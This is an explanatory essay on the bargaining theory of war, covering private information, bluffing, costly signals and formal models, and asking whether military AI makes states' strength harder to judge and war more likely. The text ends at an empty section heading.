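# Private Information, Bluffing and the Risk of War Between AI-Enabled States

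## Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

In the bargaining theory of war, a conflict between states is a negotiation over something both want, such as territory or influence, in which either side can break off talks and fight. Because fighting kills people and destroys property, both sides would do better to sign the eventual settlement at the start. Political scientists use the theory to try to explain why states go to war anyway.

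One of the main explanations for why states fight when both would gain from a deal is that each government knows things about its own forces and intentions that its rival does not, and can gain by hiding or exaggerating them. Armed forces now use AI to find targets, steer drones and plan operations, so it matters whether AI makes this old problem worse.

The modern form of the theory comes mainly from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that the usual explanations don't show why states fight instead of making a deal. Scholars often pointed to anarchy, the absence of a world government that could punish an attacker. Anarchy explains why nobody stops a state from fighting, but not why the state would prefer war to a bargain when fighting brings losses however it turns out. Others held that wars start when both sides expect to gain more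 than they lose. This doesn't explain the choice of war either, because a deal could give each side the same expected gain without the losses.

### The bargaining range

States A and B dispute a good worth 1, and x is A's share. If they fight, A wins the whole good with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The cost of fighting is a for A and b for B, in the same units as the good.

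A's expected value from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a, or p − a, so A prefers any peaceful share x larger than p − a. B's expected value from war is 1 − p − b. In a peaceful deal B keeps 1 − x, so it prefers the deal whenever 1 − x > 1 − p − b, or x < p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between p − a and p + b to war. The width of this bargaining range is a + b, the value that a war would destroy.

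Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If A's probability of winning a war (p) is 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and the remaining 0.2 is lost. A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will let A have any share below 0.7. An even split would leave A no better off than fighting, but a 60–40 split would leave each side 0.1 better off.

When one state grows stronger, the range of acceptable deals shifts but does not disappear. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range shifts to between 0.7 and 0.9, and A can expect a better deal. A lopsided balance of power is therefore no reason for war as long as both sides see it. The costs a and b are measured relative to the stakes, so they are high for two states with little to win from each other, even if a war would do modest damage.

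Fearon needed three assumptions to show that some deal is better for both states than war. There is a true probability that each state would win, even if nobody knows it. Leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, though Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. The disputed good can be divided finely enough for some split to fall within the range both states prefer to war.

### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

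If the range always exists, states must sometimes fail to find it. The simplest reason is that they disagree about who would win. Suppose that A puts its own chance at 0.6, as before, but B puts its own at 0.7. The estimates add up to 1.3, which is more than 1, and this is called mutual optimism. A still wants at least 0.5 of the good and B now wants at least 0.6, so no division satisfies both. Milder optimism can still leave room for a deal. If B had put its chance at 0.5, the range would have been half as wide as before.

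The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength, and he attributed the disagreement largely to moods and wishful thinking. Fearon asked whether clear-headed leaders could disagree too. On a strict definition of rationality, two people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. Two general staffs might read the same complicated evidence differently, but Fearon counted that as a limit on their reasoning. Fully rational leaders can disagree only if at least one of them has private information, meaning something the other does not know.

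*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal literature, distinguishes two kinds of private information. The first is about military strength, such as the quality of weapons, which affects the likely outcome of a war. The second is about preferences, such as how heavily a government weighs the costs of fighting. This second kind includes what diplomats call resolve, a state's willingness to bear the costs and risks of fighting over an issue. In the algebra, p reflects strength, and a and b reflect resolve.

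Two states can agree on each side's chance of winning and still go to war. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6, but A is unsure whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. If A demands 0.8, B will give way if its cost is 0.3, since it would then accept any demand up to 0.9, but it will fight if its cost is 0.1. A may decide that the demand is worth the risk of war.

Private information alone does not explain the war, though, because states can talk. A could ask B what it would fight over, and B could answer. If they got this right, both would avoid all the losses of the war. Fearon asked why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

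Fearon argues that states cannot settle a dispute just by asking each other how strong or determined they are, because they could not believe the reply. States want to avoid war, but they also want a good deal, and a state that seems stronger or more determined than it is gets a better one, so it has an incentive to misrepresent itself. Suppose state A eased its demands whenever state B announced that it would fight. B would then make that announcement whether it was determined or timid, and A would learn nothing. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because they carry no penalty for the speaker and nobody can check them. In Fearon's model, letting B declare its vital interests without penalty changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least when A does not choose its demands at random.

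The explanation therefore requires both private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. States with no private information would have nothing to lie about, and those that had it but no incentive to misrepresent it would share what they know and settle.

A government may also hide its strength to protect a war plan, or hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. Fearon found both exaggeration and concealment in July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". When Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador three days later that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, the warning had little effect. Meanwhile, the German chancellor was concealing how firmly Germany supported Austria, because he feared that disclosure would turn British opinion and Germany's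 Social Democrats against him. For the same reason, he avoided asking the British government a direct question. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder for Austria and Germany.

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan had more to do with hidden strength. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty percent chance if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances therefore added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew far more than Russia did about how a decade of reform had improved the Japanese army. Most historians say Japan was also willing to compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan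 planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. The second obstacle was worse because it would have remained even if Russia had believed Japan.

States can partly remedy this with costly signals, which are actions that a rival believes because the burden or risk would deter a weaker or less determined state from taking them. Fearon listed building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad, and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who failed to carry them out. These signals are more convincing than words alone. Some work because they raise the danger of war, which a determined state minds less than a timid one. A state may therefore run a real risk of a war it does not want in order to prove that it would fight one.

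Fearon was more cautious than many who cite him about how much history this explains. If hidden strength mattered greatly, he reasoned, diplomatic records should show leaders concluding from an opponent's firmness that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear case, though leaders revise their views of an opponent's *resolve* all the time. He accepted that limits on reasoning might cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do. The part of the theory about hidden strength, which is the most relevant to new weapons, therefore has less historical support than the part about resolve.

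The theory is also limited in its ability to predict which disputes end in war. Private information and reasons to lie about it are present in nearly every dispute, yet most disputes end without war. Fearon conceded that such constants cannot explain why one crisis turns violent and another does not. Erik Gartzke went further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war between rational states but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is close to random. A claim that AI raises the risk of war therefore has to rest on something that AI changes, such as the amount of private information or the size of the reward for bluffing. States partly choose how much private information there is. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* contains models in which two states start with no secrets but, when they invest in arms, find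 it worthwhile to keep each other uncertain.

### Doubt that both sides share

Common uncertainty is doubt about how a war would go when neither side knows more than the other. In the bargaining theory, it leaves the bargaining range intact. The theory therefore does not support the frequent claim that a new technology makes war more likely because nobody knows how the fighting would go.

Suppose A has fielded a new weapon that might work or fail. If it works, A wins a war with probability 0.9; if it fails, with probability 0.3. Both sides think the two cases are equally likely, so they put A's overall chance of winning at 0.6. With costs of 0.1 each, the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7, as before, and both sides can still gain from a deal.

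Uncertainty about the weapon does not prevent a deal while both sides share it, but it can once A tests the weapon in secret and learns that it works. War is now worth 0.8 to A, so A will accept no less. B, still relying on the average, will concede no more than 0.7. If B knew the test result, it would concede up to 1.0, and the two could settle at 0.9. A would like to tell B, but an A whose weapon had failed would make the same claim, because a share of 0.9 is far more than it could expect from war. B knows this, so it cannot rely on what A says.

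Uncertainty about how a war would end may help keep the peace if both sides share it. Fearon noted that if technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, states that care most about survival may find war less attractive, which widens the range of deals both sides prefer to war. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, likewise argue that states on average become more cautious when a war's outcome is harder to predict. This would not hold for leaders who like taking risks, or who each assume that surprises will favour their own side.

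### Commitment problems and indivisible goods

Some wars result from a commitment problem, where a deal fails because one side would have reason to break it later. Both states may know everything about each other and agree on which divisions of the stakes would be better than war, but still fail to settle because nobody can enforce the deal.

One version involves shifting power. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.4 this year and will be 0.8 from next year on, with the same costs. If B fights now, it can expect half of the good after subtracting its costs. If B waits, A will be able to demand 0.9 in every later year, leaving B a tenth. A would willingly promise to demand less, since it does not want to be attacked while it is weak, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. Even giving B the entire good this year would not make up for many years of receiving only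 a tenth. B attacks because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, which is how Fearon described the logic of preventive war.

A large advantage to striking first can have the same effect. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A then needs at least 0.65 of the good to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 0.45, which together exceed the whole. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out a deal. He thought it more plausible that they narrow the range of acceptable deals, leaving less room for mistakes about strength or resolve.

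The third explanation is that some goods, such as a throne or a holy site, cannot be divided. Fearon found it logically sound but weak in practice, since states can usually add money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. War is a lottery for the whole prize, so both states would prefer to toss a coin weighted to match their odds of winning and avoid the costs of fighting. But the loser of the toss might refuse to hand over the prize, which is a commitment problem.

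The two main mechanisms are information problems, which would disappear if both governments had complete and accurate knowledge of each other, and commitment problems, which would remain. Powell used the 1930s to show how much this difference matters. Britain was deeply unsure of Hitler's aims and made concessions that might have satisfied a more limited opponent. Better information brought war closer, because it made British leaders surer that they faced someone they would rather fight than satisfy. Long wars also raise doubts about whether uncertainty alone explains the fighting, since after a few years each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do. The two mechanisms can also combine, as in 1914, when fear of Russia's growing power made Berlin more willing to gamble on a guess about Russian resolve.

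### What counts as an AI-enabled state

Here, an AI-enabled state is one whose military power, intelligence or crisis decisions depend substantially on AI systems. The United States is the clearest example. Its forces rely on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data-analysis and targeting platform. A Pentagon official said Maven had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The US military is also moving towards software agents that propose targets almost at once (Tucker,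 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

Ukraine qualifies for a different reason. Its forces have built AI into a range of weapons, especially drones, to recognize targets and analyze intelligence, as the political scientist Erica Lonergan explains in Inkstick's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics*.

The term also covers states that use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to plan campaigns, advise leaders in a crisis or break into an enemy's computer networks. It does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. These uses affect bargaining in different ways. A drone that finds its own targets changes p, the chance of winning, while a model that advises a cabinet on whether to fight changes what the cabinet believes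 p to be.

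## Formal models of bargaining with hidden military strength

Political scientists check the reasoning about secrets and bluffing by writing it as a game. They specify who moves when, what each side knows and how much it values each outcome, then work out what self-interested players would do. Even the simplest game about hidden strength, with one offer and one reply, shows why a government might knowingly risk a war that a more generous offer would have prevented.

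### One offer to an opponent of unknown strength

State A makes one proposal for dividing a good worth 1, and State B either accepts it or goes to war. B is either weak or strong and knows which, while A knows only that B is weak with probability q. A would win a war with probability 0.7 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

By the same calculation that gave the bargaining range, war is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to a weak B and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to a strong B. B accepts any share at least as good as fighting. A therefore has two sensible offers, 0.5 and 0.2. An offer in between would give a weak B more than it needs and still not satisfy a strong one. If A offers 0.5, B accepts whether weak or strong, and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but a strong B fights, and war against a strong B is worth only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3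 to A.

If q is the probability A assigns to B being weak, the low offer is worth 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.5q, to A. That is more than the safe 0.5 when q is above 0.4, so A then does best to gamble on the low offer.

The general rule needs two quantities. Let D be the gap between A's two chances of winning, here 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and let C be the two sides' total costs of war, here 0.2. If the gamble succeeds, A keeps D more than it would have kept with the safe offer. If the gamble fails, A is worse off by C, because a peaceful deal with a strong B would have let A pocket what both sides saved by not fighting. A gambles when qD is larger than (1 − q)C, which rearranges to

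q > C / (D + C).

*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) gives the same result but defines q as the chance that the opponent is strong, so its threshold is D / (D + C). Scholars call A's choice the risk-return trade-off.

Suppose q is 0.5. If A makes the low offer, war follows half the time. A's expected return is 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 it would get from the safe offer, while B's average return falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The gamble destroys 0.1 of value on average, because B loses 0.15 and A gains only 0.05.

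The risk of war is zero while q, A's confidence that its opponent is weak, is below 0.4. It jumps to nearly 60 percent just above that point and then falls as q rises, because an A that is 90 percent sure of facing a weak opponent is usually right. The model gives only the odds of war, which is consistent with Gartzke's argument in *War Is in the Error Term* that chance largely decides which crises end in war.

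A becomes more willing to gamble if the gap D widens or war becomes less costly. If A's chances are 0.9 against a weak B and 0.2 against a strong one, D grows to 0.7 and the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.22. If the original chances hold but war costs half as much, the threshold drops to 0.25. If A puts q at 0.3, it would play safe in the original example but gamble in either altered one, raising the risk of war from zero to 70 percent. AI might widen the gap if more of a force's strength lay in software that rivals cannot inspect, or cut the costs if machines replaced soldiers. If A was already gambling, neither change affects the risk of war. With q at 0.6, that risk is 40 percent in all three cases.

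A cannot learn whether B is strong by asking, because B's answer would be cheap talk. A weak B gets 0.2 if A knows it is weak and 0.5 if A believes it is strong, so it would gain 0.3 from a lie that A believed. A therefore makes the same low offer to a strong B that tells the truth as to a weak B that lies.

If B were no better informed than A, the two sides would still reach a deal. With q at 0.5, both would put A's chance of winning at 0.55, and war would be worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B. A would offer 0.35, B would accept, and A would keep 0.65.

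### Results that hold for any bargaining procedure

Most real disputes involve more than a single final offer. Governments make counteroffers, call in mediators and reopen failed talks. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) asked which results hold under any bargaining procedure that lets either side refuse a settlement and fight.

States can bargain through endless procedures, so researchers relied on a theorem from economics called the revelation principle. If neither state could do better by changing its own behaviour under a given procedure, the theorem guarantees that a simpler arrangement has the same outcome. In that arrangement, each state privately reports its strength or costs, a fixed rule turns the two reports into a settlement or a war, and neither state gains by lying. If no such arrangement always keeps the peace, no summit, mediator or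 sequence of offers can either.

In the example, peace is certain only if a strong B gets at least 0.5. A weak B must get as much, because it could otherwise copy a strong one. That leaves A with at most 0.5. But A can fight without finding out which type B is, and that is worth 0.3 + 0.3q to A. When q is above two-thirds, fighting is worth more than 0.5, so A will reject the only terms that would guarantee peace. When q is between 0.4 and two-thirds, any war is caused by A's power to make a final offer, since both sides would accept an even split from an arbitrator. In general, some risk of war is unavoidable when q exceeds C / D.

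| | Gap D | Total costs C | A gambles on a final offer if q is above | No procedure guarantees peace if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Chances of 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Costs halved | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A wider gap or lower costs of war thus tempt A to gamble and also shrink the set of disputes that better diplomacy could reliably settle. One remedy is a subsidy from a third party. When q is 0.8, A expects 0.54 from war, so adding 0.04 to A's half of the prize could secure the peace. Fey and Ramsay warn that when these costs are low, the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

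Doubt about an opponent's costs is easier to resolve peacefully than doubt about its strength. Suppose both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6, but neither knows the other's cost of fighting. An arbitrator can propose a 60–40 split. War would give each side the same share on average, minus some cost, so both accept the split, however high or low their costs are. An arbitrator has no similar proposal when B's strength is secret, because that strength also affects what war is worth to A. Fey and Ramsay illustrate the difference with the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

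Fearon found more historical evidence of states doubting each other's resolve than each other's strength. According to the theory, however, doubt about strength is harder to settle peacefully.

Even when only the costs of war are secret, a procedure that always keeps the peace cannot give more resolved states better terms. If it did, less resolved states would imitate them, so all must expect the same settlement. Fey and Ramsay proved that more resolved states do better than less resolved ones only in bargaining that carries some risk of war. The existence of a peaceful procedure therefore does not guarantee that governments will use it, and most of the standard models have equilibria in which they risk war.

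### Tying hands and sinking costs

Since A will not take B's word, a strong B needs a costly signal. In 1997 Fearon divided these signals into sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs when it spends something it cannot recover whatever happens next, for instance by mobilising troops. A leader ties their hands by creating a penalty that they suffer only if they back down. The usual example is a public vow that voters would punish the leader for breaking.

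In the single-offer game, a strong B has no reason to send either signal, because A offers it exactly what war is worth and it gets 0.5 whether or not A believes it. Signals are worth sending only if B shares in the gains from peace. Suppose that once A has decided whether B is strong or weak, the two split the savings from not fighting evenly. A recognised strong B then gets 0.6 and a recognised weak B gets 0.3.

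Sunk costs are a poor way to prove strength in this model. A weak B would gain 0.3 by passing as strong, so a strong B would have to give up at least 0.3 to distinguish itself. But a strong B that A does not recognise as strong can still get 0.5 by fighting, so recognition is worth only 0.1 to it, too little to justify the signal. The signal can work if it is easier for a strong state to send, as a public weapons test is for a state whose weapon works. Sunk costs are better suited to showing resolve, since a state that cares more about a piece of territory will give up more to keep it.

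Risk separates a strong B from a weak one more effectively. Suppose B can take a step, such as sending warships into disputed waters, that starts a war with probability r and otherwise convinces A that B is strong. A weak B would get 0.6(1 − r) + 0.2r, so once r reaches 0.75 it does at least as well by admitting its weakness and taking 0.3. At that level of risk a strong B still expects 0.525, more than the 0.5 it would get by fighting straight away. The step is then convincing, but it starts a war three times out of four. Slantchev and Tarar read this literature as showing that a signal usually has to create a real danger of war to inform a rival.

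Tying hands is also dangerous because it changes which offers the leader will accept. In the single-offer model above, suppose B's leader has vowed never to take less than half and would lose 0.3 in standing by breaking the vow. If A offers 0.2, a weak B now gets −0.1 from accepting and 0.2 from fighting, so it rejects the offer, as a strong B would. If A understands this and q is below two-thirds, A offers 0.5. If A thinks the vow is empty, it offers 0.2, and a weak B that would have accepted without the vow fights instead.

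Fearon's model compared two ways for leaders to show resolve, tying their hands and sinking costs. Leaders did better on average by tying their hands, although this made war more likely than sinking costs did. Leaders in the model never bluffed with either kind of signal, because rivals would recognize a half-hearted signal as a bluff. Real leaders sometimes bluff, which Fearon acknowledged as a puzzle for the theory.

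States can convey some information through talk alone. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager (2013) changed the bargaining so that both sides share the benefits of avoiding a fight. A larger demand then makes a rival think the state is more willing to fight for better terms, although even a believable large demand doesn't always get them. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* models two states that are unsure which policy the other would like best. Talking beforehand can bring about peace between them, because their interests may be closer than they feared. Both exceptions concern what a state wants. They don't help B convince A of its military strength, because B would like A to think it is strong whether or not it is.

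### Whether mutual optimism can cause war

Game theorists have argued over whether mutual optimism could really lead two clear-headed governments to fight.

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) uses a bet on dice to argue against the idea that mutual optimism causes war. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Someone who thought only about their own die would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or better, Alice cannot win with a 4, so she should hold out for at least a 5. Bob can work this out too, so he should play only with a 6, and by the same reasoning so should Alice. Every game would then be a tie with a fee to pay, so neither of them plays.

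The same reasoning applies if the dice are replaced with secret reports on the quality of each side's troops. A general with a good report should ask why the enemy is also willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay proved that optimism alone cannot cause war when war is known to be wasteful, both sides must choose it, and either side can fall back on a settlement procedure if the other stands firm. The result also holds for leaders who take some information at face value or ignore it. Fey and Ramsay chose a setting in which optimism was the only possible cause of war so that they could test whether it was sufficient. They did not claim that every crisis is like this.

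Slantchev and Tarar replied that these assumptions removed the danger of war from the start. In the single-offer game, they call A optimistic when it is confident enough to make the low offer, and B optimistic when it is strong. War breaks out if and only if both are optimistic. On this account, optimism can lead to war without making a deal impossible. With q at 0.5 and a strong B, A puts its chance of winning at 0.55 and B puts its own at 0.6. A would settle for 0.45 and B for 0.5, so there is a division that both prefer to war. A doesn't offer such a division because it is trying to get more.

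Fey and Ramsay objected to this kind of model. When B refuses the low offer, A learns that B is strong, and A would now much rather concede half than fight. War happens only because the rules of the game don't let A make a new offer.

That objection works when B can be only weak or strong. Slantchev and Tarar gave an example with three possible opponents, whose chances of winning are 25, 50 and 75 percent. If all three are equally likely and war costs each side 0.1, the best opening offer satisfies only the weakest. A refusal rules out the weakest and leaves the other two equally likely. If the proposer could make a second offer, the best one would satisfy only the middle opponent, and the strongest would still fight.

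In another version of the model, a state satisfied with the status quo can always reopen talks when its rival chooses war. The satisfied state never concedes anything, because it can keep making useless offers and its rival has no way to attack. Peace lasts on terms the rival finds worse than war, and refusing an offer no longer conveys any information.

The disagreement is largely about whether a state can start a war that its opponent would rather avoid. In practice it can, so Slantchev and Tarar have the better account of how wars begin. The dice example is still a useful warning that a government will overrate its chances if it trusts its own secret assessments and ignores its rival's readiness to fight, which is evidence about the rival's strength.

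### Keeping secrets when proof is free

In most of these models, the strong side would prove its strength if it could, and sometimes it can do so easily. In September 1862 a Confederate army surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded its surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already beaten off a smaller force that made similar boasts, and he refused to take the enemy's word and asked to see for himself. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle.

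Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, asks why states keep their strength secret and fight if revealing it can be so easy. He answers that a rival that learns of this strength can concede, but it can also prepare for it, which was the difficulty Japan faced in 1904.

In his model, an attacker has a well-known plan and a secret alternative, such as an unexpected route, and the defender must choose which to guard against. The attacker can reveal its options at no cost and be fully believed, after which the two sides settle and share the savings from peace equally. Suppose an attacker with an excellent secret plan wins with probability 0.5 if the defender guards against that plan and 0.625 if the defender guards against the well-known one. War costs each side 0.05. If the attacker reveals the secret plan, it gets a settlement worth 0.5. If it keeps quiet and attacks,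 and the defender guesses right half the time, its average chance of winning is 0.5625, which is worth 0.5125 after the cost of war. The attacker therefore prefers war, even though it could credibly reveal its plan at no cost.

The Gulf War of 1991 is Lindsey's main illustration. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties in a direct assault on Kuwait, which the White House considered unacceptable. Iraqi commanders thought that several thousand would be enough to make the United States negotiate. They gave almost no thought to an attack through the desert to the west, for which the Americans expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. The United States could have shown Iraq that satellite navigation receivers, most of them commercial models, made this route passable. But then Iraq would have moved its best troops, and the plan would have lost much of its value. It is unclear whether Iraq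 would have left Kuwait if it had known.

A weak state can also profit from secrecy. In 1756 Britain feared that France would invade across the Channel, though France had no troop transports in the Channel ports. France encouraged the fear by pretending to continue its preparations there. Britain kept an unnecessarily strong fleet at home and sent a small squadron to the Mediterranean too late, and France took Minorca. In the standard models, overrating an opponent does not endanger peace because it leads to larger concessions. Here Britain redeployed its forces instead of conceding, which left Minorca exposed.

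In Lindsey's model, both weak and strong states sometimes fight, so willingness to fight no longer proves strength. The inference that stopped Alice and Bob from betting is therefore much weaker. The danger of war is greatest when surprise has moderate value, because the attacker reveals its plan and settles if surprise is worth little, while the defender sees the risk and makes a generous offer in advance if it is worth a great deal.

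Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, had already modelled a strong state that acts weak during negotiations so that its rival will be unprepared. As Lindsey points out, free and credible proof would restore peace in that model, because the strong state could get at least as much by revealing its strength. A state in Lindsey's model has more reason to keep its secrets, because they concern how it would use its forces, and an opponent that knows this can counter it without building anything new.

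### How states come to have secrets

In the models so far, one side starts out knowing something that the other doesn't. In *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, states create this private information themselves when they arm. Suppose state B can build a weapon without state A seeing it. If A were certain that B would build it, A would offer terms fit for a strong opponent and B would accept them. But B could then get the same terms without building the weapon, and save the money. If A were certain that B would not build it, A would offer poor terms, and B would do better to arm in secret and fight. Since neither certainty can last, B keeps its choice unpredictable, and some risk of war remains.

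Meirowitz and Sartori argue that this incentive, which holds across a large class of models, explains why governments spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of forces. Comparing their work with his own, Lindsey noted that war does not occur in their model if states have a way to reveal their strength perfectly. Inspection could therefore, in principle, prevent wars caused by uncertainty about how much a state has built.

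A state can also gain private information by studying its own forces. Governments hold exercises and test weapons partly to find out what their forces can do, and one purpose of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999 was to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should be. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) presents a model in which the state receiving an offer can first pay to learn its own strength. The other side sees neither whether it did so nor what it learned.

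The original example shows why a state would pay to learn its own strength. When neither side knew B's strength and q was 0.5, A offered 0.35 and B accepted. If B secretly runs a test and finds that it is strong, it can refuse and fight for 0.5, a gain of 0.15. If it finds that it is weak, it accepts the 0.35 and loses only the price of the test. The test is therefore worth 0.075 to B on average, and B will run it if it costs less than that. Among the offers an uninformed B would accept, 0.35 is the lowest and so gives B the strongest reason to run the test. An offer of 0.5 would remove that reason, because B would accept it whatever the test showed.

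Gibilisco and colleagues found that the risk of war is highest when learning has a moderate cost, because A then cannot tell whether B has learned. If the cost is too high, nobody learns and a deal always follows. If it is very low, B always learns and A can make its offer accordingly.

The outcome then depends on the initial uncertainty about B's strength. When that strength could vary widely compared with the costs of war, A sometimes makes a low offer meant for a B that knows its strength. B would accept if it had learned that it was weak, but an uninformed B judges by its average chances and refuses, so the two fight because B knows too little. When the initial uncertainty is smaller, A offers enough to satisfy an uninformed B, and only a B that has learned it is strong will fight. As learning becomes more expensive, B does less of it, but A also offers less, and the lower offers have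 the larger effect.

In one of the plotted cases, initial doubt is wide, and the range of possible war values for B is seven times the combined cost of war. The formulas give a risk of war of about 74 percent when learning costs less than 3 percent of the value of the disputed good. Just above that cost, the risk jumps to about 80 percent, then declines to about 39 percent as the cost rises to 11 percent. Above 11 percent, B never chooses to learn and the risk is zero.

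In the model, greater initial doubt about B's own costs of fighting can make war less likely, because it gives B more reason to investigate, and B may discover that it should accept a low offer. If the doubt is entirely about who would win, more of it never reduces the risk of war.

A technology that makes it cheaper for states to assess their own forces could therefore raise or lower the risk of war. It creates a risk where there was none if such assessments were previously too expensive to make. If states were already making them some of the time, the lower cost can reduce the risk, but not to zero.

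## Arguments that AI makes military strength harder to judge

Several writers argue that AI hides more of a state's strength from its rivals, which in the formal models can tempt those rivals to gamble on war. Some add that AI makes governments less sure of their own strength. That is a separate claim, because uncertainty that both sides share need not prevent a deal. The political scientist Jon Lindsay (not the Lindsey who modelled secret war plans) has examined each factor in the bargaining theory and thinks AI's effects are mixed.

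### What a satellite can count

A government can count a rival's tanks and warships in photographs. It can also estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres from satellite images and public records, but the images don't show what software runs inside. Two similar buildings might hold very different systems, such as one that plans air campaigns and one that recommends videos. Even a spy who stole the military system would still have to work out how well it would perform in a war.

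AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the difficulty of judging a rival's AI progress is a problem for a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under the proposal, the United States and China would each threaten to sabotage any project that brought the other close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Each would therefore have to watch the other's progress. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but a better algorithm or a more efficient use of training data can matter as much, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when its R1 model surprised American officials. American analysts might mistake a stockpile of chips for a rush to build superintelligence when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service, or they might miss a powerful new design.

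In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that AI "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, and two might go to war, each expecting to win.

This argument is incomplete, because fully rational leaders with the same poor evidence would reach the same vague estimate. Poor measurement leads to disagreement only if governments read unclear evidence in their own favour, which is plausible but outside the standard models, or if the owner of a system knows more about it than the rival does. The owner usually does know more, since it can run the system, watch it fail and see which units have it. With this second assumption, the argument follows directly from the models.

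A hidden capability matters more when it could change a war more. In the single-offer game, A gambles on a low offer if its confidence that B is weak exceeds C / (D + C), where C is the total cost of war and D is the advantage the hidden capability would give B. Suppose C is 0.2 and B may have a secret software upgrade. If the upgrade were worth two percentage points in a war, A would gamble only if it was more than 91 percent sure that B lacked it. If the upgrade were worth 30 points, A would gamble if it was more than 40 percent sure.

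Rivals had trouble judging each other's strength long before AI, because they could not count morale, training or the quality of plans. In 1904, for example, Russia was ignorant of Japanese army reform. AI makes strength harder to judge only if more of it comes to depend on factors that rivals cannot count, or if those factors change faster. Faster change seems likely. A count of tanks stays roughly right for months, but an army can update the software in its drones much more quickly than it can build new drones.

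A state may also know something about its opponent's forces that the opponent does not. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised it. Suppose A believes it would win a war with probability 0.6, but B has broken into A's command network and knows that the true probability is 0.3. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the value of the disputed good, A wants at least 0.5 of the good and B wants at least 0.6, so no division satisfies both. B cannot resolve the disagreement by telling A about the break-in, because A would then shut B out of the network.

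If A allowed for the possibility of a break-in and thought it as likely as not, it would put its chance of winning at 0.45 and accept as little as 0.35. B would concede 0.4 even if it had broken in, so a deal is possible again. But A may still prefer to gamble by demanding 0.7. It would get 0.7 if there had been no break-in and otherwise fight a war worth 0.2 to it, for an average of 0.45, compared with 0.4 from the safe demand.

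### Capabilities that lose their value once shown

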